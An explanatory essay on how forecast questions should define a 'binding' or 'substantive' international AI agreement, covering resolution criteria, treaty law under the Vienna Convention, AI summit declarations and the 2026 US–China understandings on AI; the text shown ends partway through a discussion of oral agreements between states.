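# What Should Count as a Substantive or Binding International AI Agreement in Forecasts

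## How forecast questions about AI treaties are settled

In a forecast question, people assign probabilities to a future event, and somebody later settles the question by checking what happened. Several online platforms host such questions about international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI). On Metaculus, users enter probabilities directly, and the site publishes a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. On Manifold, users bet play money, and the market price serves as the probability. On both sites, a visitor first sees a title and a number. *Forecasting AI Futures*, a Metaculus page of such questions, at one point showed a 16% chance that by 2030 the United States and China would be party to (bound by) a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". Whether 16% is encouraging or worrying depends on what would count as such a treaty. There is no standard definition,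 so each question has to include its own.

### The parts of a question

A forecast question's title states the question in one line. The resolution criteria are the written rules for which events resolve it YES or NO. They should give an exact deadline date, and they usually also name a source for establishing whether the event happened, such as an official register or reporting by major news organisations. The resolver is the person, platform or panel that applies the criteria and declares the outcome. On Metaculus only the site's administrators can do this, while on Manifold the question's author normally does. Many questions also include background text to inform forecasters, but it isn't part of the criteria, which take precedence if the two conflict.

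Metaculus likens a question's resolution criteria to a legal contract because they determine how every participant will be scored. Forecasters who want a good score therefore predict the outcome as the criteria define it, even if the title suggests something different. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* tells the volunteers who vet new questions to make sure the title matches the criteria. If the two differ, the published probability is for the outcome defined in the criteria, which people who read only the title may misunderstand.

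A question can also close without a YES or NO, in which case nobody gains or loses points. Since April 2023 Metaculus has divided this outcome in two. It calls a question "ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and "annulled" when the facts are clear but the question doesn't fit them, for instance because one of its assumptions turned out false. Either way, the question goes unanswered. For example, Metaculus asked about a US–China AI treaty in two versions, one on the condition that the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, the other on the condition that it did neither. The first condition was met, so that version counted, and it resolved NO. Metaculus annulled the second version, to which forecasters had given a 5% chance.

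### One title, many questions

Without resolution criteria, nearly every word in a hypothetical question such as "Will there be a binding international AI agreement by 2030?" has at least two readings. Real questions on forecasting platforms differ in which readings they use.

"Binding" may mean legally binding, in which case the text creates obligations under international law, whether or not anyone can enforce them. Other authors would call a rule binding only if breaking it had consequences. Some usage is looser than the legal sense, as in a Manifold question about a US–China "treaty (potentially non-binding)", which is a contradiction in legal terms.

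The word "agreement" is no better defined. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes this as falling short of a formal agreement. In September 2026 the US and China agreed, in the ordinary sense of the word, to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a communication channel, according to a Reuters report relayed in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). A broad definition might include that. Struct's *US x China tariff agreement by May 31* reproduces the rules of a betting market on trade, which count any publicly announced mutual agreement that is official and final, whether or not it takes effect.

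An "international" agreement could involve two states or nearly all of them. An "AI" agreement could include a treaty on autonomous weapons, the subject of Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal* (2021), or only a deal to limit the development of the most advanced systems, as a separate Metaculus question on the United States and China requires. A reader may care about only one of these kinds of agreement.

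The phrases "there be" and "by 2030" can also be read in more than one way. A treaty can exist as a signed text years before it binds anyone. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) has a nearly identical counterpart in which the two countries need only have signed. The dates in that question are also ambiguous. Its wording is "in the following years", and the first year listed is 2025. Metaculus resolved that part NO on 1 January 2025, so "2025" evidently meant the start of the year. Anyone who read it as "at any time during 2025" was forecasting a period twelve months longer.

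Similar problems arise outside diplomacy. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat. As the bet's deadline approached at the end of 2021, it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant, and the bettors needed an arbiter.

### The two failures

Even when the resolver applies the author's written criteria faithfully, the outcome can still mislead. A question can resolve YES on an event the author did not care about (a false YES), or NO although the thing the author cared about did happen (a false NO). The terms are borrowed from medical testing, where a test can err in either direction. Here, "false" means that the outcome does not fit the author's purpose, not that the resolver made a mistake.

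Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* calls a false YES a "spurious resolution". One example, adapted from a real tournament question, is whether an incident in the South China Sea would cost lives by 2018. The question's author had a military clash in mind, but a fatal accidental collision between a warship and a fishing boat would also have counted. Another example is whether a government will have nationalised an AI lab by 2024. If the US government had taken over Ford to secure car production, the answer would have been YES, because Ford had a division researching self-driving cars.

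Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a case from January 2026 in which many people thought a NO resolution was false. The betting site Polymarket had a market on whether the United States would invade Venezuela. American forces bombed the country and captured its president, but the market resolved NO because its criteria defined an invasion as an offensive meant to establish control over some part of Venezuela. That answer was right for a trader interested in territorial occupation but badly wrong for someone who wanted warning of an American attack.

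A little arithmetic shows what the two failures do to a published forecast. Let T be the event the author cares about and Y the event the criteria describe. Then

P(T) = P(Y) − P(Y without T) + P(T without Y).

The platform publishes only P(Y), the chance that the question resolves YES, which can differ from P(T), the chance of an agreement the question writer considers important. The chance of a false YES is P(Y without T), and the chance of a false NO is P(T without Y). Suppose, with invented numbers, that loose criteria give a forecast of 20%, that 12 of those points come from vague declarations the writer considers unimportant, and that there is a further 3% chance of an important agreement which the criteria miss. The chance of an important agreement is then 20 − 12 + 3 = 11%. If the writer tightens the criteria, the chance of a false YES might fall to 2%, while the chance of a false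 NO rises to 8% because more important agreements fail on some detail. The published forecast drops to 5%, although the title is the same and the chance of an important agreement is still 11%. The forecast was nine points too high and is now six points too low.

### What tighter wording does

Real questions on AI agreements show the same trade-off. An entry in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* (2025) at first required only an international treaty or agreement centred on AI. When a trader asked whether a deal between any two states would count, the question's creator answered that at least three countries had to sign and that the text had to be legally binding. Something like the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer would count, but the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, joint statements from the AI summits of 2023 and 2024, would not. These conditions excluded summit statements,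 the most likely source of a false YES, but they also excluded any treaty between the United States and China alone, which could easily matter more than a treaty among three small states.

Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* is much stricter. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in all areas.) It resolves YES only if there is an actual halt or cap, it applies to frontier systems, the required states adopt it, and the enforcement is real. The required states are either the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom together, or a smaller coalition that commits itself to coercing everyone else. If the intention to enforce is unclear, the default is NO. A summit statement would therefore not qualify. But if the United States and China agreed to cap the size of training runs and inspect each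 other's data centres, and the United Kingdom stayed out, the question would also resolve NO unless the two undertook to act against outsiders, even though this would probably be the most important AI agreement ever made.

Criteria can also be too loose and too tight at once. Manifold's *AI singularity props* includes a question on an agreement to restrict frontier AI research. Only two of eight listed powers need to sign, so Britain and France could resolve the question YES without the United States or China. Yet the agreement's text must also state that its purpose is to reduce the risk of extinction. If diplomats wrote "severe risks" instead, the question would resolve NO even if the agreement set a strict cap. Metaculus' checklist warns against depending on particular words in this way, unless they are formal terms with a settled meaning, because public figures under pressure tend to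 choose vaguer ones.

A question writer can add clauses for each case they foresee, but Astral Codex Ten observes that people who run prediction markets already obsess over such clauses, and that "you just can't specify every possible state of the world beforehand". The alternative is to write less. *Systematizing epistemics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contrasts putting the details into the rules at the start with stating principles and letting somebody work out the details when they are needed. Principles work better for a treaty nobody imagined, but forecasters must then predict the resolver's judgement as well as the event. Some will prefer a clear rule, even if it is cruder.

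### Checkable and relevant criteria

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* say that the site rejects any question that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to settle, unless it is important enough to justify the work. They also recommend a test devised by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which asks whether a clairvoyant could say definitely if the criteria had been met. The invented question fails this test because the clairvoyant would have to ask what "binding" means. Both rules are sensible, but they favour events that leave a clean public record, such as a signature or a deposited document, whether or not those events matter.

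Manifold's *(250M Subsidy) Will 1 or more countries ratify the TAISC AI Treaty* concerns a proposed treaty that would ban large training runs outside the remit of a new international body. The question resolves YES if a single sovereign state ratifies the treaty, meaning that it formally consents to be bound, and deposits the document with the depositary, the body that keeps the treaty's official records. Anyone could check those records in minutes. But ratification by one country with no AI industry would be enough, and it would not restrain any major developer. Parallel Forecast uses the term "trivial pathway" to describe how forecasters stop thinking about the larger issue behind a question and concentrate on an easier route to the same outcome, which here is ratification by one small government.

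Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, treat this as a general trade-off between rigour and relevance. They recommend a mix of questions, some easy to settle but of doubtful relevance and others the reverse. To measure relevance, they propose asking forecasters how likely a distant outcome is, such as a catastrophe caused by AI, first supposing that a nearer event happens and then supposing that it does not. The measure is the gap between the two average answers divided by the typical disagreement among forecasters within each case. A higher ratio means the nearer event is more informative. Their example of a useless question is whether the Red Sox will win the baseball World Series, which is easy to check but scores about zero. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues applied a related idea in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three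 forecasters with outstanding records, drew 75 questions from the interviews, and estimated how informative each would be about whether AI will cause human extinction. A question writer could compare rival definitions of an AI agreement in the same way. However, the measure depends on forecasters' opinions, so a group that shares a mistaken view of what treaties achieve will give the wrong definition a high score.

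### Who uses the forecasts

Which failure is worse depends on who reads the forecast. Metaculus runs tournaments with government agencies and nonprofit organisations that want forecasts to inform their decisions, and these readers want different things.

A policymaker deciding whether to restrain domestic AI companies needs to know whether rival states will be under comparable rules, and from what date. A false YES is the more dangerous error for them, because it suggests that rivals are restrained when they aren't. Funders considering grants for treaty drafting or diplomacy need to know whether the prospects for an agreement are changing and what might change them. A false NO is worse for them, because a very strict question may stay at 2% for years even as work toward an agreement progresses. Researchers who want to compare forecasts across platforms, or use them in a larger estimate of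 AI risk, most need to know that two numbers refer to the same event. They can accept an imperfect definition if it doesn't change.

### The five parts of a definition

Any definition of an AI agreement has to settle five matters:

- **Form:** what kind of text counts, and whether it must be binding in law.
- **Stage:** how far the agreement must have got by the deadline, from announcement through signature to the moment it binds.
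- **Parties:** which states must have joined, and how many.
- **Content:** what the agreement must cover and what it must oblige anyone to do.
- **Judge:** who declares the outcome, and on what evidence.

The invented question touches on the first four parts but leaves each open, and it omits the judge. Even if each of the five parts had only two possible readings, one loose and one strict, that title could stand for 32 different questions.

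## What separates a treaty from a political declaration

When a question requires a treaty or a "legally binding" agreement, the resolver must be able to tell one from a political declaration, a joint statement of intentions that its participants do not mean as law. International law has a test that gives a clear answer for most documents on AI, but the resolver can't rely on a document's title, and sometimes can't rely on its verbs either.

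### The definition, element by element

The test comes from Article 2(1)(a) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which defines a treaty as an "international agreement concluded between States in written form and governed by international law". A treaty can be one document or several related ones, and it can have any title.

*Agreement* means that at least two sides accepted the commitments. If the United States and China each announced a cap on training runs as national policy, the two announcements would not be a treaty.

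The phrase "between States" excludes deals with companies. A second Vienna convention, reproduced in the NUS Centre for International Law's *1986 VCLTIO* (2019), covers treaties that international organisations make with states or with each other, so the European Union or the UN can be a party.

*In written form* leaves out oral understandings between leaders, although these can still have legal force.

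*Governed by international law* is the hardest element to apply. It excludes a contract under English law in which one government buys computer chips from another. It also excludes political texts, because the lawyers who drafted the Convention took the phrase to cover the states' intention to create legal rights and duties.

A treaty can consist of several documents, so two presidents who accept the same terms in an exchange of letters may have made a treaty. A question that requires "a signed treaty document" could then resolve NO even though both countries are legally bound.

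### Why the title does not decide

States have called their treaties conventions, charters, covenants, protocols, pacts and statutes. According to the textbook chapter *The Law of Treaties*, the choice of term has no legal significance in itself. The leading illustration is *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain*, a 1994 judgment of the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court for disputes between states.

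Qatar and Bahrain both claimed the Hawar islands and disagreed about their maritime boundary. In December 1987 their rulers wrote letters accepting a Saudi proposal to send the dispute to the International Court of Justice. Three years later, at a Gulf summit in Doha, the foreign ministers of the three countries signed a document headed "Minutes". It reaffirmed the earlier commitments, gave Saudi mediation until May 1991, and allowed the parties to go to the Court after that. Qatar did so in July 1991. Bahrain objected that the Minutes were only a record of negotiations.

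The judges found by 15 votes to 1 that the Minutes were an international agreement. They looked at the document's terms and the circumstances in which the ministers had drawn it up. The ministers had listed commitments that their governments accepted, not just summarised a discussion, and that was enough to create rights and obligations.

Bahrain's foreign minister said that he had meant to sign only a political understanding, and that Bahrain's constitution would not have let him do more. The Court declined to consider what either minister had privately intended, since both had signed a text that recorded commitments. Bahrain also noted that Qatar waited six months to ask the UN to register the Minutes. The Court replied that late registration, or none, does not affect whether an agreement is valid.

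*A Delimitation Dispute* (Rosenne, 2003) likewise describes international practice as giving weight to substance rather than form. But an informal document isn't automatically a treaty. In a 1978 case, Greece relied on a joint communiqué with Turkey. The Court knew of no rule that would stop a communiqué from being a treaty, but it found no commitment in this one that would let Greece bring the case alone.

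A "joint statement" issued after a US–China summit could therefore be a treaty, even if one side later denied it. A resolver would have to decide this without a court ruling, because few forecast questions can wait the three years the Court took to decide about Qatar's Minutes.

### Signs in the text

Disputes like the one over the Doha Minutes are rare because most drafters make clear whether they intend a text to be binding. The usual signs of that intent are better evidence for one conclusion than for the other.

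| Sign | If the text has it | If the text lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| "Shall" for the main duties | Fair evidence of a treaty, since drafters of political texts avoid the word | Weak evidence against; in English translation the Doha Minutes used "may" and "will" |
| Final clauses, such as those on entry into force, amendment and the depositary | Strong evidence of a treaty | Weak evidence against for a short deal between two states, strong for a text open to dozens |
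| A clause on consent to be bound, for instance by ratification | Close to conclusive | Weak evidence against, because a signature alone can be enough |
| A withdrawal or termination clause | Some evidence, though non-binding memoranda often have one too | Very weak evidence against |
| Registration with the UN | Shows that at least one side regards the text as a treaty | Almost no evidence |
| A sentence stating that the text is not legally binding | Close to conclusive that it is no treaty | Weak evidence of a treaty |

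Registration is the sign most likely to mislead a forecaster because it looks official. Article 102 of the UN Charter requires member states to register their treaties with the UN Secretariat, but one party can apply to register a document alone, as Qatar did over Bahrain's objection. The only penalty the International Court of Justice mentioned for not registering a treaty is that the parties cannot invoke it before a UN body. The UN's treaty collection is therefore useful for finding treaties, but a missing entry is weak evidence that no treaty exists, especially in the first months after a signing.

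"Shall" has a further weakness, because states can use it to bind themselves to almost nothing. The clause "each party shall endeavour to promote cooperation", for example, is law but would be hard to breach.

### How the United States classes its agreements

In US constitutional law, a "treaty" is an agreement that needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate. Presidents make most of the country's other binding agreements as "executive agreements", which international law also regards as treaties. A question about whether the United States will join an "AI treaty" should specify which meaning applies.

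The State Department decides whether a text is binding mainly by asking whether the parties intended to create legal obligations and whether they stated their commitments precisely. Under its regulations, vague promises with no objective standard of performance are not normally international agreements. When American officials want a text to be non-binding, they write "participants" instead of "parties" and "should" or "intend to" instead of "shall", and they avoid "enter into force".

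Under a 2022 amendment to the US Case-Zablocki Act, in effect since September 2023, the Secretary of State sends Congress a monthly list of new binding agreements and "qualifying non-binding instruments". An instrument qualifies if it could reasonably have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if the senior members of the foreign affairs committees ask for it in writing. A resolver could use these lists to check whether the US government classed an AI deal as binding. However, the law exempts non-binding instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, so the lists might well omit a non-binding deal on military AI.

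### The AI summit declarations

None of the statements from the AI summits meets the Vienna Convention's test, although hosts and journalists often call them agreements. Digital Watch's *The Bletchley declaration on AI safety* calls the first, from the British summit of November 2023, a "world-first agreement". The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, supported the declaration. But in it they only "affirm" how people should design and use AI, and it has no final clauses.

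The Seoul Declaration of May 2024 had fewer supporters than the Bletchley Declaration, with ten countries and the EU according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI*. Its verbs are weaker than readers might expect from Bletchley's reputation. In the text the UK government published, the participants "support" existing efforts, "strive" to promote cooperation and "call for" more of it.

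The Paris summit of February 2025 drew participants from more than 100 countries, according to the statement on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). China and about 60 other countries and organisations endorsed that statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The statement mostly lists priorities the participants had identified and actions they had launched, so it contains little that anyone could break. The United States did sign the declaration at the New Delhi summit a year later, as did China and 84 other countries. Dawn reported that this declaration had no concrete commitments to regulate AI and instead listed several voluntary, non-binding initiatives.

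The texts of autumn 2026 are more ambitious. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards and enable verification. An AFP report in The Jakarta Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), fairly summarized the request as leaders urging "binding" safety measures. The statement itself is not binding, since it consists of requests to others and remains open for "endorsement", not for signature and ratification.

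### The Paris Call, a harder case

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced a text with much stronger verbs. The Élysée published it as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the Government of the Netherlands as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), and the Prime Minister of Canada as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The title can't determine the text's legal status, because the same words would then have a different status in Paris and The Hague.

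The signatories "commit today to establishing a structured framework for cooperation" and agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their model evaluations in a standard format. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training. Citing the Qatar judgment, someone might argue that the text is a treaty because it records commitments and heads of government signed it.

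The argument is weak for reasons unrelated to the verbs. Companies signed the same document as the states, and much of it sets out joint commitments by policymakers, researchers and developers, who could not all be parties to a treaty. A treaty meant for many states would normally include final clauses, and this document has none. Most of the governments' undertakings are also much looser than those in the Doha Minutes, where the ministers named a court and a date. The Paris signatories promise to reinforce cooperation, "recognize" the value of better reporting, and explore whether a further mechanism would help. The promise to publish findings comes closest to a legal duty, but it has no deadline.

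Sources differ even on who signed the Paris Call. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) counted six countries and ten companies the day after the meeting. The Dutch government's list has nine countries and nine companies, and omits Sakana AI, which Stanciuc had included. Two weeks later, Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). A treaty would have a depositary with an official list. Any question that counts signatures on a political declaration needs to specify whose list to use, and on what day.

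The most recent summit took place in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, with the UN as co-host. Xinhua's *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026) reports that more than 250 delegates attended from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society groups. The summit issued its Call to Action in the name of the whole meeting, so its authors are not only states. With "urge" as its operative verb, the call asks governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the AI capacity of poorer countries.

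### UN resolutions and the declaration on military AI

UN General Assembly resolutions on AI have had wider support than most of the summit texts, but they don't bind states either. Governments do not sign or ratify them, and outside the UN's own budget and internal affairs, the Assembly can only make recommendations. In March 2024 it adopted without a vote an American draft on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which more than 120 states had co-sponsored. That July it adopted a Chinese draft on building AI capacity, again without a vote. In August 2025 it set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Creating those bodies had an effect inside the UN but did not require any state to regulate AI.

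UN Security Council decisions can bind every member state. A Council decision on AI would be legally binding without being a treaty, and question writers should consider in advance whether to count one.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is the easiest of these texts to classify because it has "political" in its title, states "endorse" it, and it sets out what they "should" do, such as ensure that senior officials oversee high-consequence military uses of AI. The United States launched it in February 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, though not China or Russia.

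### "Framework" and "pact"

Vaguer words, such as "framework", are now in use for agreements that don't exist yet. In Bridgetown, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". According to allAfrica, the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that need it. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wanted states to develop it within a year, and Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that he said it should be globally inclusive.

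A framework can be a treaty, such as the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change or the Council of Europe's convention on AI. It can also be a voluntary plan, such as the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction, which a UN conference adopted in 2015, or technical guidance for companies. In 2023 the US standards agency NIST published a voluntary document titled "AI Risk Management Framework", the same words Guterres used.

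His wording the next day suggests that he was not asking for a treaty, or at least not insisting on one. In a speech to the Security Council, he again called for a "framework" on AI risk, but for lethal autonomous weapons he called for negotiations on a "legally binding instrument", as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported. A speaker who uses both terms in one speech probably means different things by them. His one-year deadline also suggests something other than a treaty. The climate convention took about 15 months to negotiate, which was fast for a global treaty, whereas the Assembly could adopt a resolution on shared testing well within a year. According to AFP's report in The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), he suggested that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing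 and basic requirements for oversight, all of which a resolution could cover on paper.

"Pact" is also used for both treaties and non-binding documents. The Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war, was a treaty, while the Pact for the Future of 2024 was a UN General Assembly resolution. The European Commission's "AI Pact" is a set of voluntary pledges by companies to apply parts of the EU's AI law early. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that the EU is renewing its push for a global AI pact after Democratic victories in the US midterm elections weakened President Donald Trump. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that Brussels was working through the G7, the G20 and the UN. The G7 and G20 normally issue leaders' statements, so a "pact" from either would probably be a political declaration.

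If a forecasting question used "substantive" or "binding" without defining it, a UN General Assembly resolution in late 2027 could reasonably justify a YES. That answer would be wrong for anyone who had read the title as a question about law.

### Should only law count?

Some question writers, such as the creator of the Manifold question on AI treaties, accept only binding texts. Others object that a non-binding deal can change states' behavior more than a weak treaty can. Each position depends on several claims, some stronger than others.

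The lawyers' side can first claim that legal status is easier to check than practical effect, and this is mostly right. The Qatar case shows that it can be hard to tell whether a text is legally binding, but nearly every text on AI so far clearly is or clearly isn't, and a resolver can usually see which within minutes. Nobody could have judged that quickly whether the Bletchley Declaration would change how companies test their models.

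The next claim, that counting declarations would make a YES almost automatic, is also right. Governments produced the Call for Control, the Paris Call and the Bridgetown call within about nine weeks of each other. This supports excluding vague texts, but it would not justify excluding a precise non-binding deal, if there were one.

The most important claim is that law, unlike political promises, constrains states. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that many researchers consider existing efforts on AI insufficient, and observes that many of these efforts depend on voluntary commitments or broad principles. It proposes a treaty with compulsory audits and the power to pause a model's development.

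The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a binding treaty does not guarantee compliance. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, and it entered into force in 1975. The Soviet Union was a party and one of the three depositaries, but it ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. The convention had no inspections that might have exposed it earlier. A 1970 forecast question on whether the superpowers would join a binding ban on biological weapons would have resolved YES, but it would have been wrong to infer that the Soviet programme would end.

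Most other parties complied with the treaty, but compliance is weak evidence that a treaty changed anything. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states often keep their treaties because they join ones that require little beyond what they would have done anyway.

The other side starts by claiming that conduct is what matters. That is true for a policymaker worried about dangerous AI, but a researcher who studies international law could reasonably want to know about the law for its own sake.

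The Basel Accord on banking is good evidence that non-binding deals can change conduct. In 1988 a committee of central banks and bank supervisors, mostly from the Group of Ten rich countries, agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk, by the end of 1992. The committee's decisions have no legal force, but its members wrote the standard into their national rules, and more than 100 countries eventually adopted it. The average ratio at large banks in the Group of Ten rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996, though pressure from investors may explain part of the rise.

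The Basel standard was a single number that supervisors could check in a bank's accounts. National regulators had power over their own banks, and a bank that fell short risked losing access to foreign markets. The Paris Call has no comparable number. Stanciuc noted that it set no shared risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA said it had no effective means of enforcement. Macron has argued for an incentive like Basel's, in which companies would have to accept the call's principles before entering a market. If the signatories wrote that requirement into national law, the non-binding text would affect companies that never signed it, including Google and Meta.

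The record on AI only partly supports the further claim that states will promise more in a non-binding text. In New Delhi, 86 countries including the United States and China signed a declaration without concrete commitments. The Paris Call was more demanding, and 18 leaders had signed it after two weeks. Neither the United States nor China signed, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the meeting. Governments may have had other reasons not to sign, but the pattern suggests that they are wary even of promises with no legal force.

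Neither side has shown that its kind of text should always count. The Soviet case shows that a binding text can fail to restrain a state determined to cheat. Basel shows that a text can succeed without being binding if it is precise and somebody has the means to enforce it at home. Since few of the AI declarations contain anything precise, requiring a treaty has so far been an easy way to screen out empty ones, but it would also exclude an AI deal that resembled Basel. A question about restraint on AI could avoid this by accepting a non-binding text if it sets a specific duty that an outsider could check, such as a numerical cap or a right of inspection. A question about law should require a treaty in the Vienna Convention's sense and include the words "legally binding" in its title.

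## Whether the Trump–Xi understandings of 2026 are an agreement

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and AI came up each time. Unlike the AI summits, these meetings produced no joint text in which a resolver could read the verbs and look for final clauses. The evidence is what each government published separately afterwards and what Trump and his Treasury Secretary said on American television.

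### What each meeting produced

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the visit with making the two countries' handling of AI more pragmatic. The leaders discussed guardrails but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). They did agree to start intergovernmental talks, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

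Xi's visit to Washington, from 23 to 25 September, yielded more, although Trump had played down the prospect. On the morning of the 24th he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China did too (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Late the next day the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announcing a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked on the channel with Chinese officials the weekend before, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Berkowitz added that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

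The leaders met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump told NBC afterwards that "we think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails", but that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition" of "minimum". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported this as an agreement to establish guardrails, which is more than Trump's words support. On the same day, Trump said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasted this with Xi's call to keep the technology under human control.

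Bessent gave the most specific account of the Shenzhen meeting in a CNBC interview on 20 November. He said the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) He counted this among the trip's major achievements, according to the Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026).

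As of 5 December, a fourth meeting is due at the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi will attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). Reuters expected the leaders to take up unfinished business on tariffs there.

### The American and Chinese accounts compared

Xinhua, China's official news agency, published China's own list of results from Washington as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the wording on AI from the American fact sheet. Xinhua also published a short English account of Shenzhen, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), and a fuller one in Chinese.

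| Point | American side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | The two countries "established" an SI Dialogue on risks and benefits | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | Both agreed to establish a communication channel for SI incidents | Both agree to establish a communication channel for AI incidents |
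| Name of the technology | Both agreed to use "super intelligence" | Not among the eight results; the list uses "AI" |
| Guardrails (November) | Trump: both think minimum guardrails are good | No mention |
| Military decisions (November) | Bessent: both agreed that humans must be involved | No mention |
| Human control in general (November) | Bessent spoke only of military uses | Xi: the two countries should ensure that AI always stays under human control |

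The two governments' September sentences on the dialogue and the channel match almost word for word, apart from the name of the technology, so officials must have settled the wording together before publishing. The dialogue and the channel are an agreement in the ordinary sense, because each government told the public that it had accepted both.

However, the row on terminology shows that the American government reported at least one mutual agreement that China's documents don't support. The White House announced that China had agreed to say "super intelligence", but China's list, published a day later, says "AI" throughout. In its Chinese-language account of Shenzhen, Xinhua used "super intelligence" only when paraphrasing Trump, who wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. Xi's remarks were about "artificial intelligence".

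The new name could also make questions resolve in ways their writers didn't intend. In AI research, "superintelligence" means a system far more capable than people. A question on whether the United States and China will make "an agreement on superintelligence" could now resolve YES on a deal about chatbots, because the American text uses the administration's word. A question that required the text to mention "artificial intelligence" could resolve NO because the text uses the new name instead.

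The two accounts of Shenzhen have almost nothing in common. Xi's sentence about human control is broad enough to cover weapons, so someone could take it as indirect support for Bessent. But Xi was saying what the two countries should do, and Xinhua did not present it as something Trump had accepted. The only joint result in the Chinese account is a decision to draw up an "action plan" for the whole relationship.

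Neither government has published a joint text on AI from any of the three meetings. After the Washington meeting, each government issued its own list of results, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) attributed the results to announcements by the two governments. According to China's list, the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication as soon as possible. Officials evidently thought that subject needed a written document, but neither side announced a plan to write one for the AI channel.

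### When spoken promises bind

The absence of a joint text doesn't settle the legal question. The Vienna Convention's definition of a treaty covers only written agreements, but under Article 3 this does not affect "the legal force" of unwritten ones, so two presidents could in principle bind their countries orally.

States have made agreements orally, though rarely. In a 1992 telephone call, the prime ministers of Denmark and Finland settled a lawsuit over a planned Danish bridge. Denmark agreed to pay 90 million kroner, and Finland agreed to withdraw its case from the International Court of Justice.

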